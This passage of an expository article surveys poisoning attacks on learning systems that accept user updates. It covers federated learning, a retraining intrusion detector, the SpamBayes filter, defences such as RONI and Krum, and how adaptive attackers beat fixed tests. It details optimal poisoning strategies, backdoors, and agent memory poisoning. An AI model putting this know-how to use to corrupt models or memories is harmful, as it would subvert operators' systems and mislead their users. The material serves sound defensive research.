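# Adaptive and fixed attackers in tests of learning systems that accept user updates

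## Systems that learn from their users, and the attackers they face

A machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training fits to examples. Many operators train a model once, test it and then leave it unchanged. Others keep taking in material from users after the system enters service, because traffic and language change or because users want a system that fits their own work. An update channel is any route by which a user's input changes the system's later behaviour. Attackers can use that route too, and an input may not reveal whether an attacker sent it. Researchers therefore test the defences of such systems by attacking them, and the results can depend heavily on whether the attacker follows a fixed method or adapts it during the test.

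Most systems that learn from their users do so in one of four ways. A network intrusion detector learns a pattern of normal traffic, flags departures from it, and retrains on recent traffic to keep up as a company adds machines. Federated learning spreads training over many devices. A phone keyboard, for example, can get better at predicting the next word from what thousands of people type, while their messages stay on their phones. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Once a developer has published a language model's weights, a hospital can download them and fine-tune a copy to draft discharge letters in its own style. An AI agent (a language model with tools such as a browser or a mail client) may keep a memory, which is a store of notes for use in later sessions. If the agent reads on a web page that a supplier has changed banks and saves that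 as a note, it may send next month's payment to a different account.

The channels differ in who does the training. The operator trains the detector. In federated learning, the participants do most of the training, while a person who downloads a model does all of it, where the developer can't see it. Memory changes a system's behaviour without any training.

### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced and named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their setting has one server and $K$ participants, or clients, each with its own dataset. A round runs as follows.

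1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients.
2. It sends each of them the current weights, $w_t$.
3. Each client splits its data into small batches. For every batch $b$ it moves the weights a short step in the direction that reduces the error $\ell$ on that batch, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. It may go through its data several times.
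4. Client $k$ returns the weights it has arrived at, $w_{t+1}^k$, and keeps its data.
5. The server averages what comes back, counting clients with more data more heavily:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total. When only some clients take part, the average includes only those clients. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

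A single client can shift a plain average by any amount. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data each return a value for the same weight. If nine return 1.0 and the tenth returns 11, the average is 2.0, double what it would be without the tenth client. Robust aggregation means combining updates by a rule meant to limit the effect of malicious ones. A simple rule would discard any value more than 0.5 from the median and average the rest, which gives 1.0 in this example.

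Step 2 matters just as much for security, because every participant in a round must receive the current weights to train the shared model. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), describes a version in which the server sends each new model to all participants, and lists observing that model among the things a malicious participant can do. Weights that an attacker can read count as released, whether they come from a training round or a public download. A client that takes part in many rounds collects a series of snapshots, which show how the model changed after each of the client's contributions.

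The privacy of the arrangement also limits how the operator can check updates. The server never receives the examples behind an update. McMahan and colleagues add that the averaging does not depend on who sent which update, so clients could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. That would be good for users, but an operator who allowed it could not trace a bad update to its sender or block the sender.

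### Poisoning and its measures

Poisoning means supplying data, updates or memories to make a system learn something its operator does not want. Raj P V and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker alters training examples (by swapping their labels, for instance) but leaves the training process alone, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the learning process or the update itself. An attacker who can only send traffic to a detector is limited to data poisoning, while a federated client can do both.

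Some poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), a paper on attacking federated learning, describes the attacker's two usual aims. The model should assign inputs with the trigger to a class the attacker has picked, and its accuracy on clean inputs should stay high. This high accuracy makes backdoors hard for defenders to detect, since a routine accuracy check won't reveal them.

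The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. For a backdoor, that is the fraction of triggered inputs that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. Benign utility is how well the system still serves honest users, including how well it learns from their updates. Freezing the system stops all further poisoning, but also all further learning. A filter that rejects every unusual update blocks some of both. McMahan and colleagues stress that one person's data will not represent the whole population, so honest updates can look unusual too.

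Neither number means much without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, they argue, a claim of security is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for example by letting an attacker with no limits flip bits in the weights. For an update channel, the threat model has to limit such things as the share of clients the attacker controls and the number of rounds in which those clients take part. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, assume the attacker has ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how tedious it is to break. They distinguish problems that no current computer could solve from those that a cluster of ordinary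 graphics processors could solve in a day.

### Attacks on learning and attacks on a finished model

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes causative from exploratory attacks, and most later classifications build on this distinction. A causative attack changes what the system learns by influencing its training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the training alone and looks for mistakes the system already makes, by probing it or studying it offline. The paper combines this distinction with two others. An attack may be targeted at a particular input or indiscriminate, and it may violate integrity (harmful inputs pass as normal) or availability (errors of every kind accumulate until the system is useless). For example, teaching an intrusion detector to pass one particular exploit is a causative, targeted integrity attack, while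 flooding it with misleading traffic until the administrators switch it off is a causative attack on availability.

Poisoning is a causative attack. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its rules, are exploratory as long as the model learns nothing from them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, keeps a similar division. It sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur, along with the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and the type of system.

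Update channels make it slightly harder to separate causative attacks, which create a fault, from attacks that find an existing one. When a detector retrains on its own traffic, a probe sent only to find out whether it gets through may also become a training example. Harmful fine-tuning changes only the attacker's own copy of a model, and a false note in an agent's memory changes no weights, but both still fit best with causative attacks because they create a fault.

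Barreno and colleagues also explain why openness to updates is a weakness in itself. A system that learns continuously changes its predictions by definition, which gives an adversary the chance to shape the change, and a gradual attack may be hard to notice. They make the trade-off explicit with a standard formula for choosing a model $f$:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \Big\{ \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda J(f) \Big\}$$

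The sum measures how badly $f$ fits the examples $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. The term $J(f)$ penalises complicated models, or models far from what the designer expected beforehand, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the influence of attackers and honest users alike, and lowering it increases the influence of both. No setting of $\lambda$ distinguishes attackers from honest users, so a defence that does so needs a further assumption. Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, observe that defences in federated learning commonly assume that most clients are honest, and they doubt that every real deployment satisfies this assumption.

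### Fixed and adaptive attackers

An attack policy is the rule that says what the attacker sends next, given what it has seen so far. In symbols, the submission at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \pi(D, w_t, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

where $D$ is what the attacker knows of the defence's design, $w_t$ the current weights and $o_1$ to $o_{t-1}$ the outcomes of earlier attempts. A fixed attacker has settled the method in advance, and none of these inputs changes it. For an adaptive attacker at least one of them does.

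The example of the ten clients shows how much each input helps an attacker. The filter around the median rejects a fixed attacker who sends 11 every round. An attacker who knows the filter's design knows that the value must lie within 0.5 of the median, but still has to guess where this round's median will fall. With the current weights, the attacker can estimate the median by training honestly on its own data, which gives a value close to 1.0. It then sends 1.4. The filter accepts this and the average becomes 1.04, a small shift that the attacker can repeat. An attacker who knows nothing about the filter could get the same result by trial, sending 11, then 3, then 1.8, and watching for the first value that moves the model.

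Researchers call all of these attackers adaptive. Szeląg and colleagues say that federated learning research still lacks a concrete definition of the term, and this broad usage supports their claim.

In work on defences it mostly refers to the design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the designers have completely specified the defence, using knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then modify the defence, the attack has to take account of the new version. *BoBa* (2024), which proposes a backdoor detector for federated learning, uses the word in the same way. A federated attacker can build such knowledge directly into training by minimising

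$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

a formula that Szeląg and colleagues take from earlier work. $L_{\text{class}}$ is small when the malicious model classifies as the attacker wants, $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ is small when the update looks normal by the detector's measure, and lowering $\alpha$ buys concealment at the price of effect. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) points out a snag when a defence uses several measures. If the attacker's penalty is 1 on one of them and 0.0001 on another, training will practically ignore the smaller. The paper therefore posits a "strong adaptive adversary" who can satisfy several measures at once, whatever their scales.

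The attacker in *Stealth by Conformity* watches the shared model from round to round and adjusts according to its own estimate of how the attack is going, without seeing the server's aggregation rule or the honest clients' updates. This attacker would not count as adaptive under *BoBa*'s definition. Conversely, an attacker who has studied a defence closely could prepare every submission before the first round and never look at the weights again.

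Szeląg and colleagues focus mainly on attackers that adapt to outcomes. In their scenario, the server detects a malicious client and disconnects it, and the client reconnects with a different attack. The client needs to know that it was caught, but not which rule caught it. Nasr and colleagues require an adaptive attacker not only to know the defence's design but also to change strategy to counter it and spend considerable resources optimising the attack. A claim that a defence withstands adaptive attacks is therefore incomplete without a description of what the attackers could adapt to and how hard they tried. Carlini and colleagues insist that running well-known attacks on their default settings does not count as an adaptive test, even when those attacks are the best available, because their inventors tuned them against other defences.

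### Kerckhoffs's principle

The case for assuming an attacker who knows the design is older than computing. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher system in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He was referring to the secrecy of the system's material part, such as tables, codebooks and machines, rather than that of the key, the short, changeable piece of information that unlocks a particular message. He reasoned that when many people hold the equipment, any engagement involving one of them could expose the system, even if none of them takes bribes.

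This is Kerckhoffs's principle: security must not depend on keeping the method secret. Barreno and colleagues follow it as standard practice when they assume that the adversary knows the learning algorithm. Carlini and colleagues apply it to defences in machine learning, and consider it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay hidden even from an attacker who cannot see inside the model. Once the attacker knows the method, there is no reason to expect an attack that ignores it. Cryptographers accordingly define security against every attacker within stated limits, as Nasr and colleagues recall. If $\Pi$ is the set of attack policies that a threat model allows, the figure that matters is the highest success rate any of them achieves:

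$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \text{ASR}(\pi) \;\ge\; \text{ASR}(\pi_0)$$

A test with one fixed attack $\pi_0$ measures only the right-hand side. A high value shows that the defence fails, but a low value doesn't show that the left-hand side is also low.

The principle concerns the method, and whether the attacker also knows the weights depends on the channel. In federated learning and with published models, the attacker has them because the operator shares them. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret, like a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh each time the model runs meet both conditions, provided the attacker is allowed to know their distribution. A single random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover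 it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

*FL-WBC* (2021) presents a defence that runs on honest clients' devices during their local training. The paper argues that no effective attack can adapt to it, because attackers lack the honest clients' data and cannot predict which clients the server will pick next or the random matrix that dominates the defence. The random matrix is a legitimate secret by Carlini and colleagues' standard, but an attacker who knows how the defence draws it can still try to find an update that survives most draws. The clients' data are a weaker secret, because nobody can replace them after a leak and a malicious client may well hold similar data.

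## An anomaly detector that retrains on live traffic

For one simple kind of intrusion detector, researchers can calculate how many poisoned inputs an attacker needs and how that number changes when the detector learns more readily. Kloft and Laskov derived the main results in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010). Their longer *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) adds proofs, another defence and more experiments.

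The detector turns each incoming request into a point $x$ in a space with many dimensions. In training, it computes the centre of $n$ points taken from normal traffic,

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

and from then on it raises an alarm for any request that lies further than a radius $r$ from $c$. Normal traffic is whatever falls inside the sphere. The method is crude but very cheap to run, and several intrusion detection systems have used it.

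Traffic varies with the time of day and the software on the network, so the detector keeps updating its centre, $c$. It adds each request inside the sphere to its training data, which shifts $c$ slightly, while a request outside the sphere triggers the alarm and doesn't change $c$. The operator fixes the radius, partly because attackers could also poison a radius that adjusted itself.

The attacker has an exploit, a request $A$ that would take over a vulnerable server, and $A$ lies outside the sphere. The attacker can send new traffic but cannot edit the stored data. The plan is therefore to send requests that fall inside the sphere and drag the centre towards $A$ until the sphere covers it. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the relative displacement

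$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

where $c_0$ is the original centre, $c_i$ the centre after $i$ attack points, and $a$ the direction from $c_0$ to $A$, as a vector of length 1. $D$ counts how many radii the centre has moved in the attacker's direction. An exploit three radii from the original centre is two radii outside the sphere, so it gets through once $D$ reaches 2.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, and also knows the exact centre at every moment. They justify the second assumption by noting that anyone who can eavesdrop on the traffic to a server sees roughly the data its detector trains on, and can compute roughly the same centre.

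### Keeping all the data, or only the latest

Suppose first that the detector never discards anything, and that the attacker sends all the traffic. The next attack point $x$ moves the centre to

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n+i+1}(x - c_i)$$

Only the part of $x - c_i$ that points along $a$ helps the attacker, and the detector ignores any $x$ further than $r$ from $c_i$. The best choice is therefore $x = c_i + ra$, the point on the edge of the sphere nearest the exploit. It raises $D$ by $1/(n+i+1)$. Adding up the steps gives

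$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad i \;\ge\; n\,(e^{D}-1)$$

The number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the distance the attacker must move the average, because each new point joins a larger average and counts for less. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph found this in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give a new proof. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors, where researchers worried that an adversary might systematically mislead the component meant to spot unusual messages.

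Now let the detector hold only $n$ points and discard one whenever it admits another. Under the simplest version of this rule, which Kloft and Laskov call average-out, it removes the equivalent of one point at the current centre:

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}(x - c_i)$$

The attacker's best point is still $c_i + ra$, but the gain is now $1/n$ every time. After $i$ points the displacement is exactly

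$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

and the attacker needs $nD$ points. With a window of $n = 1{,}000$, moving the centre two radii takes 2,000 points, against about 6,390 for a detector that keeps everything. Five radii take 5,000 points against about 147,400. Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector with this linear cost "cannot be considered secure" against an attacker who controls the traffic.

Other rules for discarding points do not protect the detector. If it removes a stored point at random, the removed point lies on average at the centre, so the expected displacement is again $i/n$. Discarding the oldest point doesn't help, since the attacker knows in advance which point that is. Kloft and Laskov had more hope for a detector that discards the stored point nearest to the new one, which should keep the stored set varied. They simulated it with 100 random points in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions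 and sent 500 attack points. The centre still moved at a steady rate, which rose with the number of dimensions and eventually exceeded the rate under the average-out rule.

Keeping all its data would also stop the detector from following honest changes in traffic. Suppose a company installs new software and its average request shifts, still inside the sphere. A detector that has stored a million requests will have moved only 0.1% of the way to the new average after the next thousand. An average-out detector with a window of 1,000 covers 63% of the distance in the same time, and 95% after 3,000 requests. For this reason, Kloft and Laskov argue that an infinite window defeats the purpose of an online detector.

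They suggest a large window as a compromise. Under the formulas, a window ten times as long forces the attacker to send ten times as many points, but the detector also needs ten times as many honest requests to catch up with a change. Both speeds are proportional to $1/n$, so the choice of $n$, like that of $\lambda$ in the formula from Barreno and colleagues, affects attackers and honest users alike.

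### What the attacker gains by reading the centre

The optimal attacker is adaptive because it must place each point on the current edge of the sphere, and to do so it reads the model's weights, which are the coordinates of $c$. Kloft and Laskov analyse only this optimal policy, but the update rule also gives the result for a fixed attacker who computes the first point, $c_0 + ra$, and sends it repeatedly.

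The first copy moves the centre by $r/n$, just as the adaptive attacker's first point does. By the second copy the centre is slightly closer to the point, so the pull is slightly weaker. With an average-out window,

$$D_{i+1} = D_i + \frac{1 - D_i}{n}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D_i = 1 - \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{i}$$

This approaches 1 but never reaches it. The centre settles on the repeated point, just as it would after a legitimate change in traffic of the same size. The adaptive attacker keeps moving the target ahead of the centre, so the pull never weakens.

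The table shows how many attack points are needed in a few cases. In each case, the detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker sends all the traffic. The first row uses a distance from Kloft and Laskov's data, in which the exploit furthest from normal traffic lay 0.179 radii outside the sphere.

| Displacement needed | All data kept, adaptive attacker | Window of 1,000, adaptive attacker | Window of 1,000, fixed attacker |
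|---|---|---|---|
| 0.179 | about 196 | 179 | about 198 |
| 0.9 | about 1,460 | 900 | about 2,300 |
| 2 | about 6,390 | 2,000 | never succeeds |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 | never succeeds |

For distant targets, a test with the fixed attacker would badly underestimate the risk. An evaluator who sent the same point a million times would find that an exploit two radii outside the sphere never got through, while an attacker who read the centre would need only 2,000 points. Close to the sphere, the two attackers' results hardly differ, and keeping all the data makes little difference either, because $e^D - 1$ is almost the same as $D$ when $D$ is small. An infinite window would therefore have given little extra protection against the exploits that Kloft and Laskov actually had.

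An attacker who sends all the traffic does not need to observe the centre. Its path is predictable, so someone who knew $c_0$, $r$ and $n$ could compute the whole sequence of points beforehand. But when honest users also send traffic, a request from the old centre pulls the moving centre back a little. The next point on the list then falls just outside the sphere, and the detector rejects it. Because the centre has not advanced as planned, the following point is even further out. A prepared list would need a safety margin, which slows the attack, whereas an attacker who reads the centre can choose each point from its current position.

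### An attacker with a share of the traffic

Few attackers can send everything that a server receives. Kloft and Laskov therefore assume that each incoming point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and from an honest user otherwise. This restriction has a similar purpose to limits on participation in federated learning. They use the average-out rule and assume for the moment that the detector accepts every honest point, wherever the centre has moved.

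An attack point still raises $D$ by $1/n$. Honest points lie on average at $c_0$, so an honest point lowers $D$ by $D/n$ on average. The expected change at each step is

$$\frac{\nu - (1-\nu)D}{n}$$

This is positive at first and shrinks as the centre moves, because the further the centre is from home, the harder honest traffic pulls it back. The two forces balance at

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

Theorem 9 in Kloft and Laskov's 2010 preprint of the longer paper (Theorem 8 in the journal version) agrees, and also gives the path towards the limit:

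$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The bracket starts at 0 and tends to 1. At $\nu = 1$ the fraction is undefined, but the expected step becomes $1/n$, which gives the earlier result $D_i = i/n$.

The limit in radii, $\nu/(1-\nu)$, equals the number of attack points for each honest one. An attacker who sends 5 requests for every 95 honest ones can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. With half the traffic, the limit is one radius. An exploit that lies further outside the sphere than the limit stays outside. The journal version prints this condition with the inequality reversed. The theorem also bounds the variance, which approaches zero as the window and the number of steps grow, so an attacker facing a large window can't rely on a lucky run of arrivals to move the centre much beyond its expected position.

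Kloft and Laskov regard this as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one for the infinite window, where a patient attacker always gets through eventually. Readiness to learn can protect the detector as well as expose it, because the detector recovers by continuing to learn from honest users. This protection lasts only as long as they outnumber the attacker by a large enough margin.

A cap on the attacker's share also reduces the value of reading the centre. If the fixed attacker repeats the point $c_0 + ra$ and the detector accepts every copy, the expected step becomes $(\nu - D)/n$ and the limit is $\nu$ instead of $\nu/(1-\nu)$. This limit also follows from the update rule and is not a result of Kloft and Laskov's. To move the centre the 0.179 radii needed to bring in the exploit, the fixed attacker would need just over 17.9% of the traffic, and the adaptive attacker just over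 15.2%. An operator deciding whether the detector is safe would care far more about whether an outsider could send a sixth of the site's requests than about this difference.

The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point fails when an attack is going well. As the sphere moves towards the exploit, it leaves some honest requests behind on the other side. The detector rejects them, they no longer pull the centre home, and the attack speeds up. But rejected honest requests are also false alarms, which an operator can count. Kloft and Laskov propose a limit $\alpha$ on the false-alarm rate: when the rate exceeds it, the detector goes back to a safe earlier centre, and the operator can switch learning off for a while. With this guard in place,

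$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers the bound $\nu/(1-\nu)$. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the bound rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The proof assumes that honest traffic is symmetric around the original centre along the attacker's direction, so that returning to the safe centre does not in itself help the attacker.

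The limit is hard to set. One that is too high could let an attack through, but with one that is too low, as Kloft and Laskov point out, the detector would hardly ever learn. Legitimate changes in traffic also cause a problem. If the company's new software produces requests that fall outside the old sphere, false alarms will rise and the guard will stop the detector from learning when it most needs to. The operator can't tell from the number of false alarms whether the cause is an attack or a legitimate change.

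### Tests on web traffic

To test whether the formulas held outside the idealised model, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute and used 2,950 of them as normal data. For attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. This gives a space of $256^3$ (almost 17 million) dimensions, though about 250 captured 99% of the variation in the data.

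The attacker's ideal point on the edge of the sphere may not correspond to any possible request. Kloft and Laskov approximated this point by joining pieces of genuine requests in suitable proportions. An attacker could then hide the result where the server would ignore it, for example in the body of a type of request that normally has none. The resulting requests can become conspicuously long.

In the first test the attacker controlled all the traffic. The detector kept a window of 250 requests and, each time it added a new one, discarded the stored request nearest to it. This rule had looked the hardest to attack. Every exploit got past the detector after the attacker had overwritten between 5 and 88 stored requests (2% to 35% of the window). The centre moved at about half the theoretical speed for the average-out rule, and Kloft and Laskov attribute the difference to the approximations.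 The linear result therefore held on real data, but with a constant less favourable to the attacker.

They then measured how far each exploit lay outside the sphere of a detector trained on 1,000 requests, and calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii and the shares from 5.5% to 15.2%, which the paper's text rounds to between 5% and 20%. They argue that needing that much traffic could make an attack on a busy site not worthwhile. The argument is weaker for a small site, because an attacker could reach the highest of these shares with only about 180 malicious requests a day if the site received 1,000 honest ones.

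Simulated attacks on the average-out detector closely matched the predicted thresholds. The furthest exploit, aimed at a Microsoft web server, was predicted to need 15.2% of the traffic; it failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. The nearest was predicted to need 5.5%; it failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. Attacks just above the threshold are slow. By the formula, an attacker with 16% of the traffic would get the furthest exploit through only after the detector had taken in about 3,300 requests, about 530 of them malicious. An attacker who sent all the traffic would need 179 requests.

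In a further experiment to find a workable false-alarm limit, Kloft and Laskov mixed poisoned and normal requests in different proportions over 10,000 steps and recorded the highest false-alarm rate in ten runs for each proportion. They settled on 0.5% as a limit that would not disrupt ordinary operation. They recommend holding back new training data until there is enough to estimate the rate with confidence, for example for 24 hours, in which case the detector adapts to changes in traffic a day late.

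These results come from one institute's traffic and a detector with a single centre. Still, theory and experiment agree unusually well for this field, and the agreement covers the best attack within the model's limits rather than just a sample of attacks. For most learning systems, nobody has a formula for the best attack, so researchers have to build attacks and count how often they work.

### A spam filter that retrains every week

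Nelson's (2010) Berkeley dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, did this for SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. The user, or an organisation with many users, retrains the filter periodically, for instance every week, on the mail that has arrived. The main attacks have the opposite aim to the one against the intrusion detector. The attacker wants the filter to classify legitimate mail as spam, so that the victim misses a message or stops using the filter.

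SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (a sign of legitimate mail) and 1 (a sign of spam). If a word appears in $n_s$ of the $N_s$ spam messages and $n_h$ of the $N_h$ legitimate ones, the filter first computes

$$P = \frac{N_h n_s}{N_h n_s + N_s n_h}$$

and then, with its default settings, pulls the score towards a neutral 0.5 for words it has seldom met:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+n_s+n_h}\cdot 0.5 + \frac{n_s+n_h}{1+n_s+n_h}\,P$$

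The filter classifies a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its most informative words into one number. A message that scores 0.15 or less counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure". Nelson considers an unsure verdict on legitimate mail almost as bad as a wrong one, because the user has to search through the unsure messages by hand.

The attacker sends mail full of words that legitimate correspondents are likely to use. Nelson assumes that the victim correctly labels every attack message as spam, and the attack works because of that label. If a word has appeared in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, its score is 0.05. After 101 attack messages that contain it, the score is 0.90. The same attack would raise the score of a common word, found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, only from 0.33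 to 0.35. Large archives therefore protect SpamBayes less than they protect the centroid detector, because a rare word's score is based on few occurrences even when the filter has stored thousands of messages.

Nelson tested this on a public collection of 92,189 messages from 2005, based on email from the energy company Enron with spam added. In the main experiments, the filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and he added increasing numbers of attack messages. He used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests the filter on each part after training it on the other nine.

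With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, the damage depended on which words the messages contained. A simulated attack with every possible word caused the filter to misclassify 96% of legitimate mail. An attack with the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts caused it to misclassify 37%. The rate was 19% with the top 25,000 of those words and 18% with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The smaller Usenet list did about as well as a dictionary four times its size, presumably because it included the slang and misspellings that people use.

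The 1% figure is a little misleading because the attack messages are enormous. At 2% of the training set, the dictionary attack contained seven times as many words as all the original mail. An attacker could get around a limit on message length by splitting the dictionary over more messages, so any threat model for this update channel would have to limit the volume of text as well as the number of messages.

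An attacker who wants to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, can use less attack mail. Nelson tested this on 20 target messages, giving the attacker a fraction of the words in each. When the attacker knew half the words, 101 attack messages were enough to get the target classed as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. Nelson also tested an attack without assuming that victims label attack mail correctly. The attackers sent harmless-looking messages with headers like those of their later spam. When these messages were accepted as legitimate and made up 1% of the training set, more than 80% of the later spam avoided the spam label, up from about 10%.

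Nelson's defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains small copies of the filter with and without the message and compares their accuracy on mail whose labels are known. If adding the message lowers accuracy far more than ordinary messages do, RONI rejects it. The threshold is three standard deviations below the median effect in a calibration set.

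RONI easily rejected every dictionary message because each one lowered accuracy by more than five standard deviations. It did much worse against attacks that targeted a single message. The table gives the share of targets that still reached the inbox when attack mail made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000 messages.

| Share of the target's words known to the attacker | Delivered without RONI | Delivered with RONI |
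|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Nelson's explanation is that RONI can detect only harm that shows up in its test mail, and a message built to block one future email may do no visible harm to any other. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages.

The attackers in these experiments knew how SpamBayes learned, but they composed their mail in advance and did not adapt it to RONI, so RONI's perfect score against dictionary attacks is a result against a fixed attack. An attacker who knew RONI's rule might split the dictionary into pieces small enough for each message to pass, which also defeats a limit on length. These experiments don't show whether enough damage would accumulate that way.

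Even when nobody was attacking, RONI excluded about 3% of ordinary mail from training, and the filter's accuracy on legitimate messages fell by two or three percentage points to 95%, although its accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%. Testing every message takes a good deal of computing. Nelson also expected the defence to slow down learning, because RONI may exclude correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam if they look very unlike earlier spam and much like some legitimate mail.

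## Federated learning: attacks that lower a shared model's accuracy

Nelson's RONI defence let an operator judge a message by how it changed the filter's accuracy on mail with known labels. A server in federated learning usually has no such examples, because the data stay with the participants. Early defences therefore compared the updates with one another and limited the influence of any that stood out. An attacker who wants the shared model to make more mistakes has to send harmful updates that don't stand out. Knowing the server's rule or the honest participants' updates may make the attack more effective.

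### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

In distributed computing, a Byzantine machine is one that may send anything at all, through a fault or because an attacker controls it. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum of updates tolerates even one. If the server adds up the updates $V_1, \ldots, V_n$ with weights $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$, the last participant can send

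$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and the sum comes out as exactly $U$, whatever $U$ the attacker wants. This requires knowing what everyone else has sent. An attacker without that knowledge can still ruin the sum with a huge value, but can't choose where it lands.

Their alternative, Krum, selects one update and discards the rest. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.) The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious. For each update it finds the $n-f-2$ others that lie closest and adds up the squared distances to them:

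$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Here $i \to j$ means that $V_j$ is one of those close neighbours. Krum returns the update with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

If Krum's score counted all the updates instead of only the nearest neighbours, two attackers could control the result. One could send an enormous vector that moves the mean far away, and the other could send that mean, which has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates. Krum also requires $2f + 2 < n$, so a group of 20 may contain at most eight attackers.

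The proof that Krum works assumes that honest updates are independent samples from one distribution, scattered around the true gradient $g$, which determines the step that would best reduce the error. It also requires

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

where $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from $g$. For 20 participants and four attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula for $\eta$ gives about 9.5, so the gradient must be more than nine times as long as the typical honest error. Participants can reduce the error by computing each update from more examples. But the gradient shrinks as training approaches its goal, and at some point the condition is likely to fail.

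The other two rules treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values participants return for a weight. The trimmed mean removes a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

Researchers first tried these rules against simple attacks. *SoK* (2025), by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, benchmarks 15 attacks and 17 defences, and traces the random-noise attack to the work that introduced Krum. In this attack, each malicious participant sends numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Yin and colleagues found that a small number of corrupted machines could significantly damage a plain average even when they sent only moderate values. Another early attack, sign flipping, multiplies the attacker's own honest update by a negative number and, like random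 noise, is a fixed attack.

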